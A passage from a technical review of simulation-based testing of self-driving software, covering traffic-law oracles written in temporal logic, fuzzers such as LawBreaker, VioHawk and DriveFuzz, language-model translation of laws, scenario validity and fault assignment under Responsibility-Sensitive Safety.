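Scores from different signals are hard to compare. Suppose a rule requires a car to stay within the speed limit and keep a minimum distance from the vehicle ahead, and the car is 3 km/h too fast and 1 m too close. "And" takes the lower score, which is −3 and comes from the speed. If the tester measures speed in metres per second, the speed score is about −0.8, so the combined score becomes −1 and comes from the distance. The car breaks the rule either way, but a search that follows the score would now focus on distance instead of speed. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Safety-Critical Driving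 Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, divide each margin by a typical size for its signal, which makes the scores comparable without changing their signs.

Small differences in how "until" is defined can change a verdict too. Article 52 covers junctions without traffic lights, and part of the formula that Sun and colleagues wrote for it is (speed < 0.5) U (no vehicle with priority ahead), where U means "until". Under their definition, the first statement must still hold when the second becomes true, so a car has to come almost to a halt even at an empty junction. Zeng and colleagues require the first statement to hold only before that moment, so under their definition the same formula lets a car drive straight through if no vehicle ahead has priority.

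### How LawBreaker searches for broken laws

Earlier languages for test rules described the whole scene from an outside view. To write a traffic-light rule in AVUnit, a driving-scenario language with its own test engine, a tester had to know each light's identifier and each vehicle's position, and had to rewrite the rule for every new map. LawBreaker's language uses the driver's point of view, with variables such as the traffic light ahead, the road's speed limit, the vehicle on the left and the current visibility, so one formula works on any map.

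Computing some of these variables requires a legal judgment. One, for example, is true when a pedestrian with right of way is ahead. To compute it, the software determines which area counts as "ahead", checks that area for pedestrians, and uses their distance to a crosswalk to estimate whether they are likely to cross. An error in that calculation would affect every rule that uses the variable.

A driver can break most laws in several ways, and LawBreaker lists them mechanically from the formula. A rule of the form "A and B" fails if either part fails. "A or B" fails only if both parts fail together. "Always A" fails if A is false at some moment, and "eventually A" fails if A stays false for the whole period. Sun and colleagues work through the rule □((a ∨ b) → c). Let a stand for "the light is red", b for "the arrow is red" and c for "the car is stationary". The list then has two entries:

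- ◇(a ∧ ¬c): at some moment the light is red and the car is moving.
- ◇(b ∧ ¬c): at some moment the arrow is red and the car is moving.

Sun and colleagues count 82 different ways to break the Chinese traffic laws they could test. The fuzzer tries to produce each one at least once, since two ways of breaking the same law may have different causes. For example, hesitating at a yellow light and rushing through it both break the yellow-light rule, but only rushing is likely to be immediately dangerous.

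LawBreaker computes the robustness of the violation, not of the law, so its signs are opposite to those in the table. If the law is □(speed < 80) and the car reaches 85 km/h, the violation ◇(speed > 80) scores +5. A score of zero or more means the car has broken the law.

The search begins with 20 random scenarios. After each run, the fuzzer scores the trajectory against every violation it has not yet produced. If a score reaches zero, the fuzzer saves the scenario and stops scoring that violation. For each remaining violation, it keeps the scenario that came closest. It creates the next 20 scenarios from these, favouring those with high scores, by recombining them and altering positions, speeds, the time of day, the weather and the types of vehicles and pedestrians. One campaign runs 420 scenarios.

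### What LawBreaker found in Apollo

Sun and colleagues tested versions 5.0 and 6.0 of Apollo in the simulator LGSVL against 24 Chinese traffic laws. Version 6.0 broke 14 of the laws, and version 5.0 broke 12 of those. They attribute the difference to a deep learning model in version 6.0 that drives more aggressively. They count sub-rules as separate laws, and the 14 come from eight articles, which cover traffic lights, lane changes, overtaking, speed in bad weather and the use of signals. They also translated Singapore's traffic laws to show that the language is general.

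In one run, Apollo reached the stop line as the light turned yellow, hesitated, and then crossed on red. In others, it drove fast through heavy rain or fog, or misjudged its distance to a turning bus while overtaking and hit it. Some violations were merely inefficient driving, such as standing still at a green light. In one case, Apollo kept circling because it did not make the lane change needed to reach its destination.

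In 173 test cases, Apollo both broke a traffic law and had an accident, 77 times with version 5.0 and 96 times with version 6.0. Sun and colleagues describe the violations as causing the accidents, but their criterion requires only that both happened in the same run. The 173 cases are therefore an upper limit on the accidents that lawful driving would have prevented.

The violation of the rule on warning signals also needs careful interpretation. According to the same paper, Apollo has no interface for hazard warning lights or fog lights. A car that cannot switch on these lights will break any rule that requires them, so the violation points to a missing feature rather than a bad decision in traffic.

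Using robustness to guide the search produced only slightly more violations than random generation. Sun and colleagues compared LawBreaker with random generation in three scenarios for each version of Apollo, with four runs of each. Averaged over the six comparisons, LawBreaker produced 23 of the 82 violations per run and random generation produced 20. The best single run reached 27. Much of LawBreaker's advantage over earlier fuzzers therefore comes from its larger set of checks, which random scenarios can also trigger.

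### Breaking more laws

Later tools mostly still expressed laws as formulas but improved the search for violations. In *Testing Automated Driving Systems by Breaking Many Laws Efficiently*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) present ABLE, which replaces the genetic algorithm with a generative model that learns to produce scenarios with probability proportional to a reward. The reward depends on robustness and shifts during testing towards laws that the driving system has not yet broken. They count 81 ways to violate the testable Chinese articles and 43 for Singapore's. ABLE found violations of 17% more laws than the best earlier method on Apollo 6.0 and 25% more on Apollo 7.0.

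*Natural Adversaries* (2024) applies LawBreaker's formulas to scenarios in which the fuzzer moves only roadside objects, not other road users, and stays within road design guidelines. Its tests still produced violations of every law violated in LawBreaker's tests, plus one more about giving way at junctions. The formulas did not have to change because they are separate from the scenarios.

*VioHawk* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2024) translates traffic laws into hazardous areas on the map. While a light is red, for instance, the area beyond the stop line is hazardous, and driving into it is a violation. At each moment the fuzzer computes where the car could physically go next and what share of that area is hazardous. It then places other vehicles to block the lawful part. This guides the search even while the light is green, when a score based on speed and distance to the stop line is a poor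 measure of how close the car is to running a red light.

Li and colleagues collected 42 scenarios in which Apollo 7.0 was known to break a traffic law and gave each tool three hours per scenario to reproduce the violation from a plain starting point. VioHawk reproduced 40, ABLE 13 and LawBreaker nine. All the tools used VioHawk's checks, so the results compare how well they search for violations. On the ten scenarios about red and yellow lights, which the two older tools were built to handle, VioHawk and ABLE both reproduced every violation, but ABLE took 19 to 102 minutes and VioHawk took 8 to 15. Nearly all of VioHawk's lead in violations reproduced comes from the other 32 scenarios, which involve overtaking, crosswalks and parking.

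Chi, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *ROMAN* that the number of broken laws is the wrong target because some violations matter far more than others. A language model rates the severity and frequency of each violation from 0 to 4, using official penalty rules and a driver training manual. Each violation's weight is the product of the two ratings divided by four. A neural network then learns to generate scenarios in which the weighted robustness of a violation is high. A police officer, two developers and two test engineers reviewed the weights.

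ROMAN's scenarios made Apollo violate all 81 clauses. At junctions of two-way roads, ABLE missed three of them and LawBreaker missed eight. The share of high-risk violations was 18.25% for ROMAN, 15.5% for ABLE and 1.75% for LawBreaker. ROMAN searches for high-risk violations using its own definition of high risk, so its lead over LawBreaker is expected. Its lead over ABLE is small. The weights change what the generator searches for, but LawBreaker's hand-written formulas, including any mistakes in them, still determine what counts as a violation.

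### Letting a language model translate the law

Writing formulas by hand takes expertise, and every country needs a new set, so researchers have tried using language models to write them. The best-known measurement is for TR2MTL, a 2024 system that converts German traffic rules and parts of the Vienna Convention into metric temporal logic, another language for rules with deadlines. *Large Language Models and Their Applications in Roadway Safety and Mobility Enhancement* (2025) reports its accuracy as 72.91% when GPT-4 reasons step by step. GPT-4 is now old, and newer models may well do better, but a test oracle with even a few wrong rules will repeatedly produce false verdicts.

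Liu and colleagues measured how much the prompting method affects a language model's output. Their fuzzer needs a short list of conditions for each rule rather than a full logical formula: what the car intends to do, where the violation happens, what other road users are doing, where the car is relative to a reference point, and what the map must contain. Two researchers agreed on the correct list for each of ten rules and compared it with the output of GPT-4o-mini, a small, cheap model.

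| How the model received the task | Rules translated correctly |
|---|---|
| One prompt, straight from law to conditions | 7 of 10 |
| One prompt, with a description of the scene as an intermediate step | 1 of 10 |
| Two prompts, first the scene and then all the conditions | 3 of 10 |
| Two stages, with a separate question for each condition | 10 of 10 |

Adding an intermediate description made the results worse until the researchers also split the second step into separate questions. The perfect score was measured on only ten rules. If they were a random sample, the true accuracy could be as low as 74% at 95% confidence.

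Ten people with a background in computer science also rated the scene descriptions. They thought the model captured the violation well but gave lower marks for the state of the other road users. The laws often don't specify that state, so the model supplied its own details, sometimes adding irrelevant road users or getting road users' behaviour wrong.

A program can catch some errors automatically. Zeng and colleagues have a language model draft a scenario in signal temporal logic, where each clause has a label naming the road user that the clause may move and those it may take into account. A program checks the labels and returns any errors to the model for repair. From plain descriptions, the method produced at least one valid scenario for 11 of 16 types of pre-crash situation. The check finds clauses that contradict the roles in the scenario, but it would not detect a wrong distance in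 a correctly labeled clause.

*Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (2026) instead translates law into Prolog, a logic programming language. Whatever the target language, someone still has to decide whether the output means the same as the law, and for many rules there is no single answer.

### Why the translation is hard

A traffic rule might require drivers to keep to a safe speed in fog. A natural reading is that the car must be able to stop within the distance it can see. With 30 m of visibility and a reaction time of 0.5 s, the speed limit under this reading is 49 km/h if the car brakes at 4 m/s² and 58 km/h if it brakes at 6 m/s². A car travelling at 54 km/h therefore breaks the rule if the tester assumes the lower braking rate but not if the tester assumes the higher one, and the term "safe speed" doesn't specify which rate to use.

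Sun and colleagues left out a few rules of this kind, including one that requires drivers to obey ferry staff and one about priority on mountain roads. For others, they chose an interpretation. For example, a flashing yellow light means that drivers may pass "after confirming safety", and the tester has to decide what in a speed trace counts as confirmation.

Any reading of a traffic law needs thresholds, and these can have odd effects. Take the condition that a car must stop within three time steps if the light is yellow and the line is no more than 3.5 m ahead. Suppose a time step lasts one second and the light turns yellow when the car is 3 m from the line, travelling at 15 m/s. If the car brakes at 4 m/s², it takes 3.75 s to stop and breaks the rule. If it brakes at 6 m/s², it stops in 2.5 s and satisfies the rule, but it comes to rest about 16 m beyond the line, quite possibly in the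 middle of the junction. Driving on would be more sensible, but it would break the rule.

A check can also turn a permission into a requirement. Article 38 allows drivers to turn right on red if they do not get in anyone's way. In LawBreaker's formula, a car turning right at a red light with a clear path must start moving within two time steps, so a cautious driver who waits for green fails the check without violating the article. Chi and colleagues reproduce a version of this formula and say that the car "must accelerate" to complete the manoeuvre. They also describe the interval in the formula as a distance, whereas LawBreaker uses it as a time.

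Exceptions also tend to get lost. Article 52 applies to junctions with neither traffic lights nor a police officer directing traffic. LawBreaker's formula checks for the lights but not for the officer, so it would flag a car that an officer waves through ahead of a vehicle with priority. A measured signal may also cover more situations than the word it stands for. VioHawk treats a car as parked on a crosswalk if its speed there is zero, but a car that has stopped for a pedestrian also has zero speed. VioHawk can partly separate the two because each of its rules also includes an intention, such as parking or crossing a junction. Liu and colleagues define violations through observable behaviour and position and treat intention as a secondary feature, which makes their rules simpler but gives up the most direct way of telling a parked car from a waiting one.

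Rules can also conflict. For example, a stationary vehicle may block the lane at a green light while a solid line separates that lane from the next one. A car that goes around the vehicle breaks the solid-line rule, and a car that stays put breaks LawBreaker's green-light formula. Sun and colleagues report a run in which Apollo remained behind a stationary vehicle at a green light as a violation. If the oracle requires every rule to hold, no behaviour can pass in this situation. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) addresses the same conflict in the car's motion planning, by ranking the rules and choosing a path that breaks the least important ones. An oracle could use such a ranking too, but someone would have to justify the order.

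Simulators often lack the features needed to test a rule, even when the rule can be written as a formula. Of the 60 Chinese rules that Sun and colleagues considered relevant, they could describe 57 in their specification language but test only 24. LGSVL had no railway crossings or traffic lights with arrows, and Apollo had no sensor to detect whether its doors were shut. They could describe all 12 highway rules but couldn't test any of them.

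Even if every testable rule were translated perfectly, it would still be unclear how much of safe driving the rules cover. *From Research to Practice* reports that driving-system testing still lacks established acceptance criteria. Practitioners at the car company in that study proposed 12 open questions. One of the two that their colleagues rated highest was how to argue that testing of an end-to-end system is complete. In such a system, learned components lead directly from sensor data to driving. The study's literature search found 16 papers on ways to test these systems, all mainly about generating critical scenarios, and one on completeness.

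### Waymo's cars in a closed construction zone

On 5 November 2026, three driverless Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, California. Waymo said that its recent encounters with construction zones on the route caused no collisions or injuries, according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). But California's Department of Motor Vehicles judged that the company's freeway operations posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because its cars had repeatedly driven into zones where people were working. On 11 November, the department barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways, as Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

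A collision check would have passed all three cars.

The problem had occurred before. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a filing with the US road safety regulator, covers 3,871 Waymo vehicles. On six occasions in April, cars in Phoenix drove past signs for closed ramps into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. According to the filing, the cars may have failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. Waymo had updated the software on every affected vehicle by 29 June, more than four months before the incident near Burlingame.

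The rule against driving in a lane closed for construction is among the easiest to formalise: □¬(car in closed lane). Its robustness score could be the distance to the edge of the closure. Supplying the data for the check is harder, because testers have to mark the closure in the simulated world with cones, signs and workers, and give the oracle the point where it begins. LawBreaker's variable for special locations can take values such as tunnel, bridge, flooded road and roundabout, but not construction zone.

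An oracle's results also depend on where it gets its data. LawBreaker takes its signals from the messages that Apollo receives, so Apollo is not penalised for failing to act on information it never received. This was reasonable in those experiments because the simulator supplied the true positions of obstacles. If a car had to recognise a lane closure on its own, the same design would hide a failure to do so, because the closure would also be missing from the data used for the check.

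The second cause in the filing is a conflict between the car's rules, in which avoiding another hazard took priority over staying out of the closure. To find this fault, a fuzzer would need scenarios that contain both a closure and a competing hazard, and a check that counts entering the closure as a failure even when the car does so to avoid the hazard.

### What an incomplete set of rules can still find

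Li and colleagues acknowledge that VioHawk cannot verify that a driving system obeys the law. They call the tool "sound while incomplete", meaning that the violations it reports are real but others remain undiscovered. Barr and colleagues use these words the opposite way, defining them by the runs an oracle accepts. Li and colleagues answer the objection that the rules are only partial by saying that the violations still lead developers to faults in the code.

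In one example, Apollo 7.0 overtook another vehicle across a double yellow line, which is illegal in New York. Researchers traced this to the code that decides whether a lane change is allowed, which checked for single solid lines but ignored double ones. The code was later patched, and Apollo 8.0 no longer makes the mistake. Checking one narrow rule was enough to find the fault, and a complete definition of lawful driving would not have made the finding more certain.

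VioHawk found violations of nine of ten further laws in Apollo 7.0, and eight of them persisted in version 8.0. Li and colleagues explain that Apollo systematically handles only basic rules, such as traffic lights, while its code for other rules is scattered or missing. Earlier law-based testing seems to have led to some fixes. When Li's team tried to recreate violations of 27 laws that previous studies had reported in older versions of Apollo, three no longer occurred because the faulty code had been patched.

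An automatic check is reliable as long as its rule means what the law means. Li and colleagues checked their results by hand and found no false alarms, but they judged the results by their own translation of each law. The double yellow line rule needs almost no interpretation. But a car can fail LawBreaker's right-turn formula because it waited for green, and a developer who fixed that "violation" would make the car less likely to wait at red lights.

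## Which driving scenarios are valid, and who is at fault

A check can correctly report a violation that reveals almost nothing about the driving system. *DynNPC* (2024), a paper on testing in simulators, gives the example of another vehicle hitting the car being tested from behind after it has already stopped. The collision check is right to report contact, but almost any driving software would have failed the same run, so the result doesn't separate good systems from bad ones, and there may be nothing for a developer to fix.

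Searches tend to produce such runs because they are an easy way to cause a crash. Zhong and colleagues point out that a tester can force a crash by putting a stationary object in the ego vehicle's path. AV-Fuzzer and DriveFuzz also favour scenarios with small gaps between vehicles, which reckless driving produces more quickly. *DynNPC* attributes a high rate of false positives in earlier work to fuzzers repeatedly altering the other vehicles' movements before the run, without regard to what the ego vehicle does during it.

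### Four tests of a scenario

Calling a scenario valid can mean four different things.

| A scenario should be | Example of one that is not | When a fuzzer can check |
|---|---|---|
| well-formed for the simulator | a pedestrian has no starting position | before the run |
| physically possible | two cars overlap at the start, or a car stops dead from 50 km/h | positions before the run, movements during it |
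| realistic in traffic | every car on a motorway drives at 30 km/h | partly before the run, by limiting speeds and behaviour |
| fair to the ego vehicle | a van rams the ego vehicle while it waits at a red light | usually after the run, because the answer depends on what the ego vehicle did |

A scenario can pass some of these tests and fail others. The example of a van ramming a waiting car is realistic, because such crashes happen, but it is unfair. The slow motorway is unrealistic but fair, since a car that crashes there has probably driven badly.

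It therefore matters which test a paper applied. Zhong and colleagues call AutoFuzz's scenarios valid because they created them through CARLA's programming interface, and they spot-checked 1,000. Using the interface mainly shows that the scenarios are well-formed, and the evidence that they are fair is weaker. The researchers confirmed that each driving system could reach its destination on an empty road. They also examined some of the collisions by hand and judged that correct driving would have avoided them.

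### Limits set before the run

AutoFuzz keeps scenarios well-formed by following a grammar that lists the parts a scenario must have and the values each part can take. A pedestrian, for example, needs a type, a starting position, a heading and a speed. CARLA would eventually reject malformed scenarios, but generating and checking many of them would waste much of the testing budget.

The tester can narrow the search further with ranges and linear constraints, such as a minimum distance to the car in front or a target speed for one vehicle that is at most half of another's. If a randomly drawn scenario breaks a constraint, AutoFuzz draws new values. If a later mutation breaks one, AutoFuzz changes the mutated values to the nearest ones that satisfy the constraint.

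These limits do not guarantee that other vehicles move realistically. In the right-turn scenarios described earlier, the car in front starts at 2 to 5 m/s and then changes to a target speed of 0 to 2 m/s, but the published ranges do not limit how quickly it slows down or how sharply it steers. They would allow it to go from 5 m/s to a standstill in 0.1 s, a deceleration of 50 m/s². Whether the car moves realistically therefore depends on how CARLA moves it.

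A fuzzer could derive the missing limits from the road surface. The same list sets friction between 0.7 and 0.9. At 0.9, tyres can produce an acceleration of at most about 0.9 × 9.8 = 8.8 m/s² in any direction. A car at 5 m/s therefore needs at least 0.57 s to stop, and a car at 15 m/s cannot follow a curve with a radius below about 26 m. A trajectory that breaks either limit is physically impossible.

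Kim and colleagues use simpler limits in DriveFuzz. All road users must start at least a few metres apart and clear of buildings and other fixed objects. If one does not, the fuzzer picks another random position for it. This takes 300 retries on average and about 2,000 in extreme cases, but all of DriveFuzz's own modules together take only 6% of the testing time because the simulation is much slower.

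Vehicles can drive at no more than 20 mph (8.9 m/s), and pedestrians can move at no more than 6 mph (2.7 m/s). Kim and colleagues give these as examples of conservative caps. Nothing can appear in the middle of a run, and each road user keeps one of four navigation modes throughout:

- Autopilot: it obeys all traffic rules, using the simulator's exact data.
- Manoeuvre: it carries out a timed sequence of driving forward and changing lanes.
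- Linear: it heads straight for its destination and ignores traffic and obstacles.
- Immobile: it stays where it starts.

The fuzzer can mutate a road user's starting point, destination, speed and path, but not its navigation mode. Kim and colleagues want to exclude impossible events while keeping unusual ones, such as a person on a motorway, who could be the driver of a broken-down car.

They argue that the limits rule out a pedestrian who stands still until the ego vehicle is close and then jumps in front of it. This is true because no navigation mode combines waiting with walking, but the limits do not rule out every unavoidable collision. Suppose a pedestrian in linear mode walks out from behind a parked van, 3 m from the ego vehicle's path. At 2.7 m/s, the pedestrian reaches the path in 1.1 s. A car travelling at 15 m/s covers about 17 m in that time, but the braking car from the earlier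 examples needs 35.6 m to stop.

AutoFuzz's right-turn scenarios are designed so that a pedestrian waits until the ego vehicle comes within a trigger distance of 10 to 50 m, then starts to move. At 10 m, the car can brake to a stop in time only if it is travelling at less than 7.2 m/s (26 km/h). Whether the scenario is fair therefore depends on the car's speed when the pedestrian starts to move, which is unknown before the run.

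### Checks during and after the run

One solution, used by *DynNPC*, is to generate other vehicles' behaviour while the simulation is running. A fuzzer that does this can account for the ego vehicle's current speed and position before it lets another vehicle cut in.

The oracle can also declare a run invalid afterwards. *Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions* (Chambers, Russell Bernal and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach for small drones. Its fuzzer, SaFUZZ, tests how drones handle badly timed commands, such as a human pilot trying to take control during take-off. It waits until the drone reaches the chosen state, then sends the command after a random delay.

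The oracle is a decision tree that sorts each run into one of three groups:

- Invalid: the intended conditions never arose, or the delay was so long that the command arrived in the wrong situation.
- Passing: the test ran as planned and the drone met every criterion.
- Failing: the test ran as planned and the drone missed at least one criterion.

A run belongs in the invalid group if the drone has already finished taking off when the command arrives, because the run cannot show whether the drone would have obeyed during take-off. A normal response should therefore not count as a pass, nor an odd one as a failure of the take-off logic. The drone is supposed to abandon its mission when a pilot takes over, so a check that counts mission completion as success would also give the wrong result.

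Chambers and colleagues ran 11,160 tests in 248 hours, and 77 of them failed. They grouped similar runs into 11 distinct failure cases and reviewed these with the system's lead architect. Seven were genuine faults in how the drone changed between states, and one was a fault in the underlying autopilot software. In the other three, the decision tree rejected correct behaviour because it did not account for the autopilot treating several commands as the same flight mode. The tree took about six hours to build and another hour or two to correct.

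Chambers and colleagues then tried six of the cases on a real drone. They reproduced four, including one in which the drone switched rapidly between two modes and nearly crashed before the pilot intervened. The other two both involved a geofence, a virtual boundary that the drone must not cross. The researchers suspect that the simulator models geofences poorly, so a run can satisfy every condition in the decision tree and still be misleading because the simulator models the surroundings inaccurately.

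A driving fuzzer could use the same three groups. If a van rams the ego vehicle at a red light, the run is weak evidence of a defect. Recording it as a pass would also be wrong, because the run does not show that the ego vehicle can handle anything difficult.

### The rear-end dispute

DriveFuzz has no such group, so it reports every collision as a failure. Four of its 33 new bugs come from collisions in which another road user approached the ego vehicle from behind or from the side. Bugs 13 and 14 are in Autoware, and bugs 26 and 27 are the equivalent ones in CARLA's Behavior Agent.

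Kim and colleagues count these as defects because the ego vehicle had the information it needed to react. Its laser scanner covers all 360 degrees, and its perception software detected the approaching vehicles. But the planner adjusts the path only for objects in front of the ego vehicle, so it did not accelerate or steer away. Kim and colleagues classify the cause as a missing feature.

Their argument is stronger in the security setting they have in mind. They assume an attacker who can move nearby vehicles but cannot tamper with the car's software. To exploit these four bugs, the attacker only has to approach the car from behind or from the side, with any vehicle and in any weather. The attacker would be to blame for the crash, but a manufacturer would still want to know that the car makes no attempt to escape.

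The opposing view starts from traffic law. *DynNPC* cites the Uniform Vehicle Code, a model traffic law for US states, under which the rear driver is generally responsible for a rear-end collision. Hu, Guo and colleagues (2021), who work for Baidu's security division, add in *Coverage-based Scene Fuzzing for Virtual Autonomous Driving Testing* that reckless drivers can cause accidents that the driving system cannot avoid even if it behaves correctly. They conclude that such collisions should not count as the system's safety violations.

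Avoiding a collision may also require breaking the law. If a car is waiting at a red light with traffic on both sides and a van is about to hit it from behind, the car can escape only by driving into the junction. DriveFuzz would then report a red-light violation, so the car fails the test whether it stays or moves.

Kim and colleagues are not entirely consistent. They say their limits on spacing and speed are partly meant to prevent false positives in which the ego vehicle is not at fault. Yet they found bugs 13 and 14 with a strategy that adds only immobile road users and road users in linear mode, which ignore everyone else. Developers had not confirmed any of the four bugs when the paper appeared, but they were still reviewing most of the others too.

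Separating blame for a collision from faults in the software resolves part of the disagreement. In Bug 12, another road user cuts in less than a metre in front of the ego vehicle, and Autoware's planner ignores it even though perception has recognised it. Most people would blame whoever cut in, but a planner that ignores a recognised obstacle directly ahead is still faulty. The planner's failure to account for traffic from behind is just as well documented, but whether a driving system has a duty to get out of the way remains in dispute.

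### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

The best-known attempt to define such duties mathematically is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) developed it at the driver-assistance and self-driving technology company Mobileye and described it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. They argue that a car surrounded by other cars cannot guarantee that none of them will hit it, and that a car that avoided all such situations could never leave the car park. They therefore aim for a car that never causes an accident, rather than one that is never in an accident.

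RSS is an interpretation of the duty of care, a legal principle that people must take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. It turns five common-sense rules into formulas. Drivers must not hit the car in front, cut in recklessly or take the right of way by force. They must be careful where they cannot see well, and they must avoid an accident if they can do so without causing another.

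For a car following another in the same direction, the minimum safe distance is

d_min = max{0, vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + aρ)² / (2b_min) − v_f² / (2b_max)}.

- vᵣ and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars.
- ρ is the rear driver's response time.
- a is the most the rear car might accelerate during that time.
- b_min is the least the rear car will brake afterwards.
- b_max is the most the front car might brake.

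The formula describes a worst case in which the front car suddenly brakes as hard as the model allows, while the rear car speeds up for the whole response time and then brakes only as hard as it must. The two cars should stop just short of touching.

The rear car in this example is the braking car from the earlier examples, with vᵣ = 15 m/s, ρ = 0.5 s and b_min = 4 m/s². The front car also travels at 15 m/s, with b_max = 8 m/s², and a is 2 m/s². The rear car might cover 7.5 + 0.25 = 7.75 m before it brakes, reaching 16 m/s. It would then need 16² / 8 = 32 m to stop, while the front car needs 15² / 16 = 14.1 m. The minimum distance is therefore 7.75 + 32 − 14.1 = 25.7 m.

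| Assumption | Minimum distance |
|---|---|
| Values as above | 25.7 m |
| Rear car brakes at 6 m/s² or more | 15.0 m |
| Front car might brake at 10 m/s² | 28.5 m |
| Front car might stop instantly | 39.8 m |

The last row also gives the minimum distance to a stationary obstacle under RSS. An obstacle 40 m ahead is just far enough away, but one 37 m ahead is too close, even though the braking car stops 1.4 m short of it.

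Being too close obliges a driver to respond, but does not by itself make the driver responsible for a collision. The rear car may take up to the response time to react, then must brake at b_min or harder until the distance is safe again. The front car must not brake harder than b_max. If the cars collide, the one that broke its rule is responsible. The rear car can therefore be innocent, as in Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues' example of a car that rolls backwards down a hill into the car behind it.

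For cars in neighbouring lanes, RSS also defines a safe sideways distance. A situation is dangerous only when both distances are unsafe, and whichever became unsafe last determines which car must act. If the cars were already in the same lane and the gap shrank, the rear car must brake. If they were nearly side by side and one drifted towards the other, the drifting car must stop moving sideways.

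As a result, two runs with the same impact can have opposite verdicts. Suppose the ego vehicle is 20 m behind another car, both travelling at 15 m/s, when the front car brakes at 8 m/s². The ego vehicle reacts after 0.5 s and brakes at 4 m/s². It needs 35.6 m to stop but has only 34.1 m, so it hits the front car at 3.5 m/s (13 km/h). If the ego vehicle had been following at 20 m for some time, it is responsible, because it should have dropped back to 25.7 m. If the front car had just cut in, the front car is responsible, because it kept moving sideways when there was too little room. An oracle has to examine the moment when the situation became dangerous to tell these cases apart.

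The ego vehicle might be partly at fault in the cut-in case. Under the fifth rule, if another driver misbehaves and the ego vehicle can still avoid a collision by a legal manoeuvre, it must do so. A manoeuvre is legal if it stays within the model's acceleration limits and doesn't break the ego vehicle's duties to other road users. In this case, braking at 6 m/s² would have stopped the ego vehicle 7.8 m short of a collision.

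This rule offers a middle position in the rear-end dispute. RSS does not routinely require a car to speed up when another approaches quickly from behind because, as Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues explain, that duty could contradict the duty to brake for a car in front. But a car must move into an open lane beside it if doing so would prevent the crash. Bugs 13, 14, 26 and 27 would therefore count as failures only in runs where the ego vehicle had such an escape, which DriveFuzz does not check.

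### Filtering collisions by fault

Several testing studies use RSS. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019) uses the RSS safe distances in an automated search for failures. *Efficient statistical validation with edge cases to evaluate Highly Automated Vehicles* (2020) uses the RSS following-distance formula in simulation and notes that RSS can assign responsibility for a collision to whichever party did not respond properly.

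A filter that assigns fault to only one vehicle will not suit every scenario. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), which checks RSS by formal proof, notes that two cars driving towards each other in the same lane share responsibility for avoiding a collision. In Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues' version, both cars must brake, but the one on the wrong side of the road should brake harder.

Hu and colleagues built a fault filter into ASF, a fuzzer they used to test Apollo 5.0. The filter is meant to keep only collisions that were the ego vehicle's fault. When the simulator reports a collision, ASF assigns fault based on who was involved and how they had been moving, but the paper does not give the rule for doing this. The paper also contradicts itself about which collisions the filter keeps. The algorithm stores crashes in which the ego vehicle was at fault, which fits the stated purpose, but the accompanying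 text describes storing those in which it was not.

In 40 runs, ASF found two collisions and one near miss. In one of the collisions, Apollo crossed a double yellow line to get around stopped vehicles and hit a traffic cone, which would be Apollo's fault under any fault rule. Hu and colleagues do not report how many collisions the filter removed, and 40 runs would be too few for a reliable estimate.

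AutoFuzz applies a cruder rule that ignores collisions in which the ego vehicle had stopped to avoid the impact. This excuses a car that is hit while waiting at a red light, but it would also excuse one that wrongly pulled out in front of a lorry and then stopped in the lorry's path to avoid a collision.

DriveFuzz's published bug list gives a rough idea of how many bugs a fault filter could remove. The four disputed bugs are 12% of the 33 new bugs and 16% of the 25 that caused collisions. Bug 19, in Behavior Agent, involves the same kind of close cut-in as bug 12. If the filter also removed these two, the shares would rise to 18% and 24%.

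The share of failing runs could be much higher, because one bug can cause many of them. For example, DriveFuzz found an average of 19 misbehaviours with its driving quality score switched on, and all of them came from bugs 12, 13 and 14. A filter that excused close cut-ins and impacts from the side or from behind might therefore remove them all, along with the main evidence that the score helps.

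### What strict limits exclude

Strict limits reduce false alarms, but they also remove events that happen on real roads. DriveFuzz caps other vehicles at 20 mph, so they can rear-end the ego vehicle only when it is travelling more slowly than that. The cap also excludes a driver who runs a red light at 40 mph. Its pedestrian cap excludes someone sprinting for a bus, while AutoFuzz's right-turn scenarios allow pedestrians to move at up to 4 m/s, or about 9 mph.

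Road friction is a clearer example of how restricting scenarios can miss bugs. AutoFuzz's right-turn scenarios keep friction between 0.7 and 0.9. DriveFuzz adds patches with very little grip, and its bugs 28 and 29 came from a strategy that adds only such patches. In bug 29, Behavior Agent keeps increasing power while the wheels slip, and the car lurches out of control when it reaches dry road. A fuzzer restricted to good road surfaces would probably have missed this bug.

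Excluding rear-end collisions altogether would omit an especially common type of crash. Zhong and colleagues cite figures from the US road safety regulator showing 975,000 crashes in which the leading vehicle had stopped, more than for any other type in their table, and 428,000 in which it was slowing down. Tests that put the ego vehicle behind cover only one of its two possible roles in these crashes. On public roads it will also be in front, and a tester may want to know whether it could have moved away to avoid being hit.

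RSS has the same difficulty with its assumptions about braking. With b_max = 8 m/s², the ego vehicle can follow at 25.7 m. If the car in front brakes at 10 m/s², its stopping distance is 2.8 m shorter than the formula assumes. An ego vehicle that used all the leeway in the formula would hit it without breaking any rule, and a filter based on RSS would discard the collision. With a higher b_max, the filter would keep more of these collisions, but cars would have to leave larger gaps. At the extreme, a car would have to treat every vehicle ahead as stationary, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say would make normal traffic impossible. They want regulators to set the values, with different ones for wet or icy roads.

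Filtering runs afterward loses less information than limiting scenarios beforehand, if the fuzzer keeps the excused runs. It could store them separately, with the reason each was excused. The four disputed bugs would then not count as failures, but a developer could still learn from them that the planner ignores what is behind the car.

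## What counts as failure for a reinforcement-learning agent

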